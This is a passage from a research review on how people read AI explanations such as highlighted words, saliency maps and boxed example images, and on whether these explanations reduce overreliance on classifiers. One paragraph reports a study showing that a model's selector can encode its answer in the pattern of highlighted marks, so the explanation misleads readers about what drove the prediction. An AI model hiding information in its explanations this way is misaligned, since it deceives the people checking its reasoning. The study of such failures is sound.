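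In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so their trust depended at least partly on what the charts showed. But they rated the model just as ready for deployment as the other participants did, and they were no more likely to voice suspicions. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Participants with more machine learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower ratings.

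The survey had no group without charts, so it cannot show that the charts made people more willing to deploy the model. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, but they measured understanding rather than willingness. They gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar income data and a model trained on it. Those with an ordinary programming notebook got 59% right and took about 20 minutes. Those with one of two kinds of attribution chart got 44% or 42% right and took between 4 and 5 minutes. Those with interactive dashboards got 41% or 42% right, although the dashboards required more mental effort than the charts.

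This is better evidence of lost understanding, because the questions had right answers and people with charts chose fewer of them. The groups with charts scored barely above the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options counted as correct. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Each question included a wrong option that looked obvious on the charts, but people in the notebook group saw such charts only if they opened a hint or made their own, so that option was less likely to mislead them. They also had to work harder to get any answer, and may have learned more about the model from the extra work.

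### The reply that people check when checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance results mostly from a choice about how much effort to make. A person can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer, and chooses by weighing the effort of each against its likely benefit.

As a simplification, suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, a correct answer earns a reward *B*, and a careful check always leads to the correct answer. Checking then raises the expected reward by (1 − *a*)*B*, so it is worthwhile only if people value the effort of checking at less than that. If the AI is right 80% of the time, this limit is 10 cents for a 50-cent reward and 0.2 cents for a 1-cent reward. An explanation reduces overreliance if it brings the effort from above the limit to below it. On an easy task, people can already check with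 little effort without the explanation, and an explanation that takes as long to follow as the task itself saves no effort.

To test the argument, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 online participants find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

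| Comparison | Maze size | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route or answer only | 10×10 and 25×25 | 170 | No clear difference in overreliance |
| Highlighted route or answer only | 50×50 | 170 | Less overreliance with the highlight |
| Highlighted route or written directions | 25×25 and 50×50 | 340 | Less overreliance with the highlight |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze | 50×50 | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |

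In the 50×50 mazes, the highlighted routes also raised overall accuracy, so people weren't just rejecting the AI's answers indiscriminately. A small exploratory experiment made the errors more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong answer.

In the last experiment, 76 people solved mazes with an AI's help. They could see only the AI's answer and earn 100 credits, or also see an explanation and earn fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a 25×25 maze than in a 10×10 one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. So people were willing to give up more credits for the explanations that saved them more effort.

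The result for written directions is the hardest to reconcile with the persuasion view. The directions listed every step ("left, up, right" and so on), and following them took a lot of work. People who received them did not accept more wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's choice, although they should have accepted more if any explanation makes an AI seem competent. However, trust had less chance to affect these results than those of Bansal and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues called the system "the AI" and its answers "suggestions" to isolate the effect of effort, whereas Bansal and colleagues named their system Marvin.

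### Whether the reply covers highlighted text

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that, in the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, judging a review was too easy for an explanation to save effort, and the LSAT explanations were too complicated. This would explain why the explanations did not help, but not why people accepted more wrong answers about beer reviews, because an explanation that doesn't change the effort of checking should leave overreliance unchanged too.

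The account can be extended to cover this if highlights make a superficial check much easier but a careful one no easier. A reader who would otherwise have read the whole review can skim the coloured words, see that they support the AI's answer, and feel that the answer has been checked. The comments about reading faster fit this explanation. But it works only because the highlights are one-sided, so if it is right, much of the persuasion view is right too.

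The account also fits mazes better than reviews. A highlighted route is enough to check the AI's answer to a maze, but a reader has to go through the whole review to find out that the AI misclassified it, so checking takes as much work as doing the task. Longer texts don't make checking easier relative to the task, as larger mazes did, because they also contain more unmarked text to read. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlighted phrases and image patches are incomplete explanations in this sense, and that their study did not test them.

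Their argument is more convincing when a single passage can answer the question, as with the encyclopedia sentence about Einstein's birthplace. A longer document takes more effort to search unaided, but the highlighted sentence takes no longer to read, as in the larger mazes. The account therefore implies that highlights should reduce overreliance most for factual questions about long documents, and should help little when the answer depends on the text as a whole. Testing this would require an experiment that varied both the length of the text and whether one passage could answer the question, which neither the maze studies nor the review studies did.

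## The view that readers misjudge what the highlighting says

The two views so far both assume that people read highlights correctly, though they disagree about what people do with them. But even if a faithful attribution method gives a word a score of 0.6 and a program shades it at 60% strength, a reader may conclude that the word mattered more or less than that. Faithfulness cannot prevent this mistake, because it concerns how accurately the score reflects the model, and the mistake happens later, when the reader interprets the shading.

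Some of these mistakes are visual, such as seeing a larger patch of colour as more important. Others come from what readers already believe about which words should matter or why someone would highlight text.

### Rating how much a word mattered

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) measured the gap between the importance shown by highlighting and the importance readers perceived. They showed 50 crowdsourcing workers 150 short sentences from English online reviews, with words shaded red to explain how a model had judged the sentiment. For each sentence, workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one randomly chosen word had been to the model.

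The researchers chose the strength of each shade at random, separately for each worker, instead of taking it from a model, so colour was the only information workers had about what the supposed model had done. If workers still rated long words higher than short ones, the cause had to be the display or the workers themselves.

Nobody can say what rating a 60% shade deserves, so the researchers did not mark the 7,500 ratings as right or wrong. They tested which properties of a word, besides its colour, helped to predict its rating. For this they used an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, which adds up a separate curve for each property:

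hidden score = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + the worker's own tendency

The curves can bend, so a property may raise ratings up to a point and then lower them. The last term accounts for workers who rate everything high or low. Cut points then turn the hidden score into a rating. They can be unevenly spaced because the step from 2 to 3 may differ in size from the step from 6 to 7. The cut points in this study were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22, so a hidden score of 6 becomes a rating of 5.

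| Property | Effect on the rating | F |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the word's colour | Stronger colour, higher rating | 728.9 |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Lower when other words are darker | 4.4 |
| Word length | Rises up to about 8 characters, then falls | 4.2 |
| Position in the experiment | Higher for later sentences | 2.1 |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | 1.8 |
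| Sentiment of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | 1.6 |

All six effects were statistically significant. F measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, so it is only a rough guide to the effect's size. But the fitted curves show the same pattern, with the curve for colour covering by far the widest range. People mostly rated what the colours showed, with smaller distortions.

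The workers' comments help explain some of these misjudgments. One worker rated "Best" a 2 because the other words were a deeper red, which suggests that people compare the shades within a sentence rather than giving each shade a fixed meaning. Another gave a full stop a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because punctuation did not seem important. Workers also treated very pale shades as no colour.

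Ratings were still rising after 150 sentences. Schuff and colleagues suspect that workers gave cautious ratings at first to leave room for more extreme cases. If so, the effect of repeated exposure has more to do with how workers use the rating scale than with the highlights.

Two follow-up studies tested whether these effects were specific to the first set-up. In one, 25 German speakers rated words for a supposed fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and repeated exposure again affected the ratings, and capital letters and grammar now did too, but the colour's rank did not. An initial capital added 0.41 to the hidden score, about a quarter of the average distance between two ratings. A time expression such as "today" scored 1.70 higher (about one rating point) than a punctuation mark of the same colour.

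The other study replaced the random shades with Integrated Gradients scores from a real sentiment model. Word length still affected the ratings, but sentence length and repeated exposure had no significant effect.

### Two attempts at a correction

The study with real scores also tested two ways of reducing the distortions. Its 60 participants each rated words in 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with bar charts and 50 with corrected colours.

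The bar charts show the importance scores separately from the text. Each word gets an equal area, and the height of its bar shows its score on a scale from 0 to 1. A word's length therefore no longer affects how much ink it gets, and readers can judge each bar against the top and bottom of the scale.

The colour correction keeps the shaded text but adjusts the shades to cancel the expected misreading:

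1. Use the statistical model from the first study to predict how important a word will seem, given its colour, length, sentiment and so on. Average the prediction over all 50 workers and 150 sentences in that study.
2. Predict how important the word's original score would seem on a neutral reference word. To find a suitable reference, the researchers sampled 10,001 combinations of word properties and chose the one with the median prediction.
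3. Subtract the second prediction from the first. A positive difference means that readers will probably overrate the word.
4. Make the colour slightly lighter if the difference is positive and slightly darker if it is negative.
5. Go on to the next word, and keep going round the sentence in smaller and smaller steps. Several rounds are necessary because changing one colour alters the rank of the others.

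In the sentence "many thanks 2scompany …", the model predicted that readers would overrate "thanks" and underrate the rest. After 100 rounds of correction, "thanks" was lighter, the other words were darker, and almost all the predicted bias was gone. In Schuff and colleagues' other printed examples, the procedure removed between 76% and 100% of the predicted bias. These percentages come from the same model used to choose the corrections, so only new ratings could show whether the method worked.

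The next table shows which properties affected those ratings. The p-value is the probability of an effect at least this clear if the property had no influence, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Property | Ordinary colours | Bar charts | Corrected colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes (p < 0.0001) | No (0.38) | Yes (0.02) |
| Position in the experiment | No (0.26) | Yes (0.03) | No (0.64) |
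| Sentence length | No (0.23) | No (0.90) | Yes (< 0.0001) |
| Sentiment of the word | No (0.06) | No (0.05) | Yes (0.002) |
| Capitalisation | No (0.43) | No (0.45) | Yes (0.02) |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes (0.0002) | Yes (< 0.0001) | Yes (< 0.0001) |

The bar charts removed the effect of word length, which suggests that the coloured area had caused it. But people still compared words within a sentence, although the fixed scale should have made that unnecessary. Readers probably also lose some of the speed that makes highlights attractive, because they have to look back and forth between bars and words, but the study did not measure this.

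The colour correction did less well. Schuff and colleagues count its flat curve for position in the experiment as a success, but position had no significant effect with ordinary colours in this study either. The correction also left an effect of word length and introduced three effects that were not significant with ordinary colours. It was based on the first study, which used random shades and in which words in long sentences seemed less important, so it darkened such words. If readers of the new sentences did not have that bias, the correction would have created the opposite one.

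### The influence of neighbouring words

How important a highlighted word seems may depend more on the words on either side than on how its colour ranks in the whole sentence. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) uses "New York" as its motivating example. If an explanation scores the two words separately, the shade of "New" might change how important "York" seems.

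Participants rated words from 150 Wikipedia sentences for a supposed fact-checking model, again from 1 to 7. The analysis covers 64 people who saw random shades and 36 who saw SHAP values from BART, a language model from about 2019. Jacovi and colleagues treated two neighbouring words, such as "ice hockey", as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia.

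| Neighbour of the rated word | Random shades | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Pulls the rating towards its own importance (p = 0.04) | No significant effect (0.49) |
| Left, not the same phrase | Pushes the rating away (0.002) | No significant effect (0.37) |
| Right, same phrase | No significant effect (0.58) | Pulls for pale words, pushes for medium ones (0.01) |
| Right, not the same phrase | Pushes the rating away (0.049) | No significant effect (0.06) |

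If the shades were random, a dark "New" would make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, while a dark "since" in "New York since" would make "York" seem less important. Psychologists call the first effect assimilation and the second contrast, and know both from other kinds of judgement. People may read a familiar phrase as a whole, so that importance spreads from one word to the next, but compare unrelated words with each other.

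Jacovi and colleagues stress that both the group shown SHAP values and the group shown random shades showed differences between left and right neighbours and between phrases and other pairs. But the pairs with a significant effect differed between the groups. They suggest this is because SHAP values within a sentence depend on each other, unlike random shades. The SHAP group was also little more than half the size of the other. Neighbouring words probably affect how people read a highlight, but these results are too inconsistent for a designer to predict which words people will overrate.

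The earlier findings replicated better. Word length and repeated exposure affected ratings in both groups, though sentence length affected them in neither. Jacovi and colleagues also list capitalisation as replicated, but its effect was far from significant in the SHAP group (p = 0.71). Only word length distorted all five sets of ratings with ordinary colours, from the first English study to the SHAP group.

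### Comparing the map with one's own

People seem to check highlights against their own idea of what matters, as with the full stop that seemed too unimportant to be coloured. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) develop this idea into a mathematical theory of how people read saliency maps on images. In this theory, people first expect the AI to give the same answer as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their belief towards the answer whose map is more similar.

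Suppose that the AI has labelled a photograph as either a quill or a toaster, and a reader has to guess which. Bayes' rule combines the reader's initial belief with the evidence from the map:

P(quill | map) = L(quill) × P(quill) / [L(quill) × P(quill) + L(toaster) × P(toaster)]

P(quill) is the reader's belief before seeing the map. L(quill) represents how likely the reader would be to draw such a map to justify "quill". It falls exponentially as the AI's map and the reader's own map become less similar, following a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 for how people generalise from one thing to another:

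L = λ × exp[−λ × (1 − s)]

Here λ sets how quickly a map's influence fades as the two maps become less similar, and s is their cosine similarity. This is the sum of the maps' pixel-by-pixel products, divided by the square root of each map's sum of squares. It is 1 for maps with the same pattern and 0 for maps with no overlap.

For an illustration with invented numbers, divide the photograph into three parts.

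| Part of the photograph | AI's map | Reader's map for "quill" | Reader's map for "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The squared values in each column add to 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products: 0.80 for "quill" and 0.36 for "toaster". With λ = 5, the exponential parts of L are 0.368 and 0.041, and the factor λ cancels out. If the reader initially gave "quill" a probability of 30%, the new probability is 0.3 × 0.368 / (0.3 × 0.368 + 0.7 × 0.041), or about 79%.

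This calculation doesn't use the AI's actual answer. If the AI had answered "toaster" because of something on the left of the photograph, the same map would be faithful, but the reader would still become more confident in "quill". According to the theory, a faithful map misleads people whenever the AI bases its answer on the part of an image where they would look for a different answer.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs and ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. The classifier was right on 30 of the photographs and wrong on 59. In a task adapted from the researchers' 2021 experiment with maps and example images, participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and the researchers used their answers as the initial beliefs. Another 46 people also saw saliency maps, computed by running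 the classifier on 1,000 partly masked copies of each photograph. Two other groups marked the regions they considered important for a label, with 65 people marking regions for the true label and 72 for the alternative. The researchers averaged these drawings to stand in for the maps that readers would have drawn.

| | Correct predictions without a map | Correct predictions with a map | Theory's prediction with a map |
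|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

These percentages come from the researchers' regression coefficients. Without maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, as they would if they expected the classifier's labels to match their own. The maps helped when that expectation was wrong, but made people's predictions less accurate for 33 of the 89 photographs. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so some of those drops may be due to chance. Others may be due to blurry maps, which are hard for anyone to interpret.

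Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy, which is high for a theory with one adjustable number, λ. Much of the variation between photographs came from whether the classifier was right, and initial beliefs alone would largely capture that. The full theory's advantage over initial beliefs is therefore better evidence, since it predicted people's answers significantly more accurately. It also did better than versions with a cruder measure of similarity or without Shepard's law. The test covered only images, so it doesn't show whether readers compare highlighted words with their own choices in the same way.

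### The purpose that readers supply

Even someone who judges every shade correctly may misunderstand why the words are marked, because the highlighting doesn't show the reason. A student may highlight a passage because it is a definition, or because they expect to forget it, find it confusing or disagree with it, and another reader needs to know which. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that people understand AI systems by analogy with human behaviour and fill in whatever an explanation leaves out.

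Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two purposes that readers may think a highlight serves. If the highlight is a summary, the model first picked out the important words and then decided from those words alone. If the highlight is evidence, the model decided from the whole text and then picked out words that support its decision, so an unmarked word may have mattered a great deal.

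The main example is a model that seems to guarantee that the highlighted words summarize the text. A selector chooses some words from the text, and a predictor uses only those words to give the answer. Researchers usually call such highlights faithful because they know exactly which words the predictor received. But the selector can learn to work out the answer itself and then pass on words that lead the predictor to it.

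Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model in which a selector highlights words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The text is a review of a film about the history of Iran, which the reviewer found interesting but disappointingly short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and replacing it with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. But the selector was also trained to choose words that people would choose, so it passes on only "disappointed". The highlight correctly shows the predictor's input, but a reader who takes it for a summary of the words that mattered will wrongly conclude that "Iran" played no part.

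The selector could even encode the answer in the pattern of its marks, such as by marking commas for one answer and full stops for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to work out a model's answer from the positions of the marks alone. For one model's verdicts on film reviews, the program was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It also did better than chance in all the other cases they report, though sometimes barely. The positions contained information about the answer, but this does not prove that the predictor used it.

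Their solution is to reverse the order of the steps. The model first answers from the full text, the selector then chooses some words, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. Readers can safely treat the highlighted words as evidence for the answer, but the highlight may not include all the evidence.

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP offer no such check. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reading the heatmaps from these methods as evidence that may be insufficient on its own, or as a set of comparisons between parts of the input. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes maps that explain why a model chose a class from maps that explain why it chose that class over another, and warns that people may misinterpret a map that answers a different question from theirs.

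Jacovi and Goldberg tested models rather than readers, so their account of what people suppose is an assumption. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) provide some support for it in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 participants faithful explanations of simple models and asked them to judge one statement about what an explanation showed and another about something it left open. Participants understood feature importance, which is closely related to highlighting, better than counterfactual explanations or a description of the model itself. But they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from feature importance, and they were overconfident when they did.

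### From rating a word to using an explanation

Rating how much one word mattered to an imaginary model is very different from using an explanation to make a decision. The ratings also measure how much people think a word mattered, not how dark it looks. The worker who doubted the red full stop may have seen the colour accurately but not believed it, which was sensible because the colours were random. In Yang and colleagues' theory, people normally reason by combining a map with their prior beliefs. The higher ratings for emotional words are therefore weak evidence that anyone misread the highlights.

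The effect of word length is harder to explain this way. People might believe that long words matter more, since short ones are often "the" or "of", but they would presumably believe the same when looking at bar charts, where the effect disappeared.

Whether such a distortion matters depends on the task. A reader looking for Einstein's birthplace in an encyclopedia only has to notice the highlighted sentence, so a slightly wrong impression of its importance would do no harm. The risk is greater for an auditor checking whether a hiring model relies on "he" and "she", because people tend to underrate the importance of short words.

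A more recent experiment with a full task gives the objection only weak support. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had 455 online participants judge from heatmaps, in three colour schemes, whether an image classifier was right. The schemes made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did affect confidence. People with visual impairments were less confident than others with every scheme, and the gap was larger with some schemes than with others. Average accuracy was 51.4%, barely better than guessing, although average confidence was 73%. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is only about 0.08. People who can hardly use the maps have little accuracy to lose from a bad colour scheme, so the experiment cannot show that perception is unimportant when the maps are useful.

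There is better evidence that misreadings cause errors when they come from readers' beliefs. Yang and colleagues had participants predict a classifier's answers, and some maps led them to predict wrongly. There is no comparable result for the visual distortions. A direct test would show the same scores to one group as shaded words and to another as bar charts, then have both groups predict the model's output or verify its answers. If the bar charts changed people's ratings but not their performance on these tasks, designers could reasonably ignore the effect of word length.

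## Whether highlights improve the reading of examples

Most of the practitioners gave up on unmarked film reviews because they had to search for the relevant part. Highlighting the relevant part of an example should spare readers that search, but it could also make a poor match look convincing. To test this, an experiment has to show people the same examples with and without highlights. Few experiments have done this, and most of those used photographs.

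### Matching a region of one photograph to a region of another

The method in *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, by Kenny, Delaney and Keane, puts one box on the new photograph and another on a training photograph. It works on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. The later layers of such a network divide a photograph into a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, and describe each cell with a long list of numbers. The method uses these descriptions as follows:

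1. Score every cell of the new photograph with a class activation map and select the cell with the highest score.
2. Retrieve the 50 training photographs whose overall descriptions are closest to that of the new one.
3. Score the cells of those 50 photographs too, and discard any cell that scores no more than a fifth of the highest score in its own photograph.
4. Among the remaining cells, find the one whose description is closest to that of the selected cell.
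5. Draw a box around each of the two cells.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

minimise ‖ω − C(n, i, j)‖ over all n, i and j, subject to M(n, i, j) > max(Mₙ) / α

Here ω is the description of the selected cell in the new photograph, and C(n, i, j) is the description of the cell in row i and column j of neighbour n. The double bars stand for the distance between these two descriptions. M(n, i, j) is the importance score of the neighbour's cell, max(Mₙ) is the highest score in that neighbour, and α is 5 in the version that people saw.

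The importance condition stops the method from choosing a region that looks similar but had little to do with the label. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the selected cell shows a slice of lemon and the search has three candidates left.

| Candidate region | Distance from the lemon slice | Importance | Cut-off (a fifth of the highest score in its photograph) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
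| Yellow tablecloth | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Discarded |
| Lemon pulp | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 | Chosen |
| Whole lemon | 6.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 | Too distant |

The tablecloth is the closest match, but it contributed too little to the classification of its own photograph.

To choose α, Kenny and colleagues covered the selected regions in the training photographs, trained the network further on the altered photographs, and measured how far its accuracy fell. With α between 3 and 20, accuracy fell significantly further than when they covered random regions. The regions highlighted in the examples therefore tend to be ones the network relies on. But the method chooses the examples themselves by similarity, not influence.

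Highlights can add information that the examples alone don't give. In one case from a second version of the method, designed for other kinds of network, a network had classified a zebra as a fence. The highlights linked the blue background and grass in the zebra image to similar areas in photographs of fences. Someone who saw the fence photographs without highlights might have guessed that the zebra's stripes looked like bars to the network.

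### The pot pie that the network called a lemon

Kenny and colleagues tested the boxes on 163 people recruited online. Each person saw 24 photographs that the network had misclassified and 8 that it had classified correctly. Each photograph came with the network's label and one training photograph as an explanation, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct. The researchers divided the misclassified photographs into two sets of 12 and showed each person one set with boxes and the other without.

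| Group | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 82 people | No boxes | Boxes |
| 81 people | Boxes | No boxes |

The main reported difference is between average ratings of 1.93 for set B with boxes and 1.77 for set A with boxes (p = 0.03). This compares two sets of photographs, both shown with boxes, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the boxes. Kenny and colleagues note that people rated set B higher in general, which could account for the whole difference.

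In a later analysis, the researchers separated out the photographs whose labels were officially wrong but had an average rating above 2, three in set A and four in set B. The same four photographs in set B averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which tests only for an increase. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. Because the researchers chose these photographs after seeing the ratings, and report this effect only for set B, it is weak evidence that boxes change people's judgments at all.

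If the effect is real, it has two possible explanations. One of the ambiguous photographs shows a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network classified as "lemon". The boxes link the lemon on the pie to the pulp of a lemon in the training photograph. Kenny and colleagues argue that this improved people's calibration. The photograph does contain lemon, so a person who notices what the network responded to is right to judge the label less harshly. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that the boxes may simply have made an error seem less wrong. Someone who needed to identify the dish would be worse off for accepting "lemon".

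The boxes seem to have raised ratings only for ambiguous photographs. This fits better calibration, but it also fits persuasion, because a box can hardly make a label more plausible when nothing in the photograph resembles the labeled object. A better test would use photographs in which the label is definitely wrong but the marked region looks right, such as a yellow ball that the network labels a lemon. People should notice the ball and lower their ratings if boxes improve calibration, whereas if boxes persuade, the ball's resemblance to a real lemon in the next photograph should raise the ratings.

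The study also can't show whether boxes helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, because the eight correctly classified photographs served only as attention checks. It didn't report how long people took either, so it provides no evidence that boxes made the examples quicker to read.

### Boxes that made people reject more labels

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, made the same comparison with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong labels. They built two classifiers that compare photographs patch by patch. Each classifier retrieves the 50 most similar training photographs, reranks them by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and chooses the most common label among the top 20. EMD-Corr measures how similar the patches are before pairing them, while CHM-Corr pairs them first.

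The explanation showed up to five training photographs that had the predicted label, with boxes around the patches that had affected the ranking. In early trials, nine or more pairs of patches made the display too crowded, and three gave too little information. Some participants saw the same explanations without the boxes. Everyone also saw the classifier's label and confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. Each group had about 60 people, and each person judged 30 photographs.

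On photographs of everyday objects and animals, the boxes made no significant difference to accuracy. People with boxes were right 78.9% of the time with EMD-Corr and 77.2% with CHM-Corr, compared with 77.7% and 77.6% without boxes. People who saw an ordinary classifier's label and confidence, with no examples, were right 81.6% of the time, but they judged a different set of photographs.

The boxes significantly raised accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, which most people can't tell apart. For the groups without boxes, the shares of labels accepted and rejected in the next table are calculated from each group's accuracy and overall rejection rate, assuming that exactly half the labels were right.

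| What people saw | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMD-Corr, examples only | 64.1% | 93% | 35% | 1.09 |
| EMD-Corr, examples with boxes | 67.6% | 85% | 50% | 1.04 |
| CHM-Corr, examples only | 65.7% | 93% | 39% | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr, examples with boxes | 69.7% | 86% | 53% | 1.17 |

With boxes, people caught far more of the classifier's errors, but they also rejected more of its correct labels. Their ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones (d′, estimated from group averages) hardly changed, which suggests the boxes mainly made them stricter. Being stricter improved their accuracy because half the labels were wrong and people without boxes accepted too many labels.

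The classifiers were right much more often than that on the full test set, where they labeled 85% and 83% of the bird photographs correctly. If people behaved the same way with that mix of right and wrong labels, their accuracy would be about 84% without boxes for both classifiers, and 80% or 81% with them. The boxes would improve accuracy only if at least about a third of the labels were wrong. However, people might become less strict once they noticed that errors were rare.

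This is the opposite of the persuasion that the pot pie example might illustrate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people lost confidence in a label when some of the boxes fell on background or other uninformative patches. Kenny and colleagues showed a single box on the most important region, which would more often contain something that supported the label. If this explains the difference, people become more sceptical when shown more of what the classifier used and less sceptical when shown only the best match. No experiment has tested this by varying the number of boxes.

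Nguyen and colleagues plotted the time people took per photograph but drew no conclusions about speed.

### Expecting the AI to agree

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) asked people to predict which of two labels a classifier had chosen, a form of forward simulation. The experiments with boxes had instead asked people whether a label was right. Each of the 631 participants in the 2021 study made predictions for 150 photographs. The classifier, based on ResNet-50, had labelled 50 of these correctly and 100 incorrectly.

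There were 15 conditions, which combined three features of the display:

- the two labels had either their real names or the names "Category A" and "Category B";
- participants saw no examples, two helpful examples of each category, or two examples of each chosen with varying helpfulness;
- the images had no saliency map, a map in colour, or a map that blurred the unimportant parts.

This would give 18 combinations, but the researchers left out the three that had neither real names nor examples, where people could only have guessed. When a condition included maps, they highlighted the examples as well as the new photograph.

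To find helpful examples, Yang and colleagues used a second model to stand in for the person. For each possible set of four examples, they calculated the probability that this model would choose the classifier's label after seeing only those examples:

helpfulness = f(chosen label) / [f(chosen label) + f(other label)]

Here f measures how well the new photograph fits the two examples of a category. If the fit is 0.09 for the label the classifier chose and 0.01 for the other one, the helpfulness is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. Helpful sets had to score above 0.8. In the conditions with varying helpfulness, the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many of those examples pointed towards the wrong prediction.

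People with real names, helpful examples and maps made better predictions than people with only the photograph and the real names.

| Photographs | Correct predictions, no explanation (76 people) | Correct predictions, full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Yang and colleagues call the pattern in the middle column belief projection. It reflects people's expectation that the classifier will agree with them, which is also the starting point of the group's later theory of saliency maps. A person who always knew the true label and always expected the classifier to choose it would predict every correct classification and none of the errors. With this mix of photographs, that person would be right 33% of the time. The explanation made people expect more disagreement, which helped them predict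 errors but made them miss some of the correct classifications.

The gain here also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The explanation raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 when the classifier was right. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs in the experiment, but if it were wrong on fewer than about 36%, the explanation would lower overall accuracy.

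### Separate effects of maps and examples

The full explanation combined maps and examples, but Yang and colleagues could estimate the effect of each from the other conditions. The table converts their regression coefficients into factors that multiply the odds of a correct prediction. These odds are the chance of a correct prediction divided by the chance of an incorrect one, so a factor above 1 means that people predicted better.

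| Comparison | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Maps or no maps | Odds multiplied by 1.5 | Odds multiplied by 0.57 |
| Any examples or no examples | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Helpful examples or examples of varying helpfulness | No significant effect | Odds multiplied by 2.2 |

The maps reduced the odds that people chose the true label by a factor of about 1.5 when the classifier was wrong and 1.75 when it was right. So the maps seem to have weakened people's general assumption that the classifier agreed with them, without helping them tell when it did. The boxes on the birds had much the same effect.

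The helpful examples improved people's predictions for the photographs that the classifier got right and did not worsen them for the others. But part of this advantage may come from the comparison with misleading examples. The researchers also used the classifier's answer to choose the helpful examples, so the examples contained a hint about what to predict. To avoid such hints, Hase and Bansal had people predict new cases without an explanation.

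Familiarity with the categories changed the effects. Seven other people had rated whether they could match photographs to the names in each pair. When the names were familiar, participants were better at predicting correct classifications and worse at predicting errors, as belief projection implies. Maps reduced both tendencies, so they helped most with errors on familiar categories. In one case, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The map showed that it had given more weight to the weathervane than to the building, which looks odd to anyone who knows what a barn looks like.

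Examples helped most when the classifier correctly identified an image from an unfamiliar category. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can use photographs of each to learn the difference. For familiar categories, examples made people slightly worse at predicting the classifier's output when it was correct.

Maps and examples therefore seem to serve different purposes, which is a reason to combine them. But the main analysis doesn't show whether a map makes an example easier to use. It estimates the effect of maps across all the conditions, including those without examples, where the only map was on the new photograph. The overall effect could come entirely from the map on the new photograph.

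### Matches that people do not see

A box on an example helps only if the reader can see why the two marked parts match. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two bird classifiers that learn typical parts of birds from training photographs. The models classify a new photograph by finding parts that resemble the learned ones. The explanation shows each learned part with the region that matches it, so highlighted examples are built into the model.

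In one test, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation. Each study had 50 participants, and d′ is again calculated from group averages.

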